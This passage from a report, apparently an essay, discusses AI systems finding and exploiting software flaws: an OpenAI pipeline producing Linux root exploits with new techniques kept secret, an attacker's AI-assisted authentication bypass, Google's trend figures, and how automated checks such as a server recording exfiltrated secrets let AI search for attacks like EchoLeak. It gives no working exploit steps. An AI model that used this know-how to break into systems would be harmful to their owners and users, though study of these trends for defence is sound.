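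The Linux run went further than the tools Stenberg had described. In a sample of 166 of its attacks, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) lists them by type. Five are "data-only" techniques, which gain control by changing the kernel's data instead of making it run the attacker's code. OpenAI has kept the details secret for safety reasons.

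The agents did invent new ways of exploiting a flaw once they had it, but within families of technique that experts had already named. This is more original than finding one more memory error, but less original than realising that packet sizes can reveal information about a conversation, which gave attackers something new to look at. The new methods could defeat a defence that relied on the old techniques being the only ones.

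Another case is closer to the false premises in this report. In 2026, Google's security researchers identified an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says they believe the attacker developed the exploit with AI. As The Next Web explains, the program required users to prove who they were, but its developers had written an exception that contradicted this rule. Fuzzers and traditional scanners look for crashes and dangerous flows of data, and this code caused neither. Finding the flaw meant working out what the developers intended and noticing that another part of the program contradicted it. Forgotten exceptions are a familiar kind of mistake, but finding this one took much the same reasoning as looking for false premises.

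Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing both the types of flaw people discover and how fast they discover them. Published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). But Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and attack those who haven't installed them than to look for unknown flaws.

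The Linux search worked at such a scale partly because a program could check whether an agent had gained complete control of the virtual machine, so thousands of attempts could run without anyone watching. The AI models that found errors in Lean had an equally clear test, a proof of `False`. An AI system could search for paths like EchoLeak in the same way, because a server can record whether the secret arrived. The ant farm is different because every step works as the designer intended. Before a program can search for that attack, somebody has to decide that sending live ants to someone who didn't ask for them counts as a failure.
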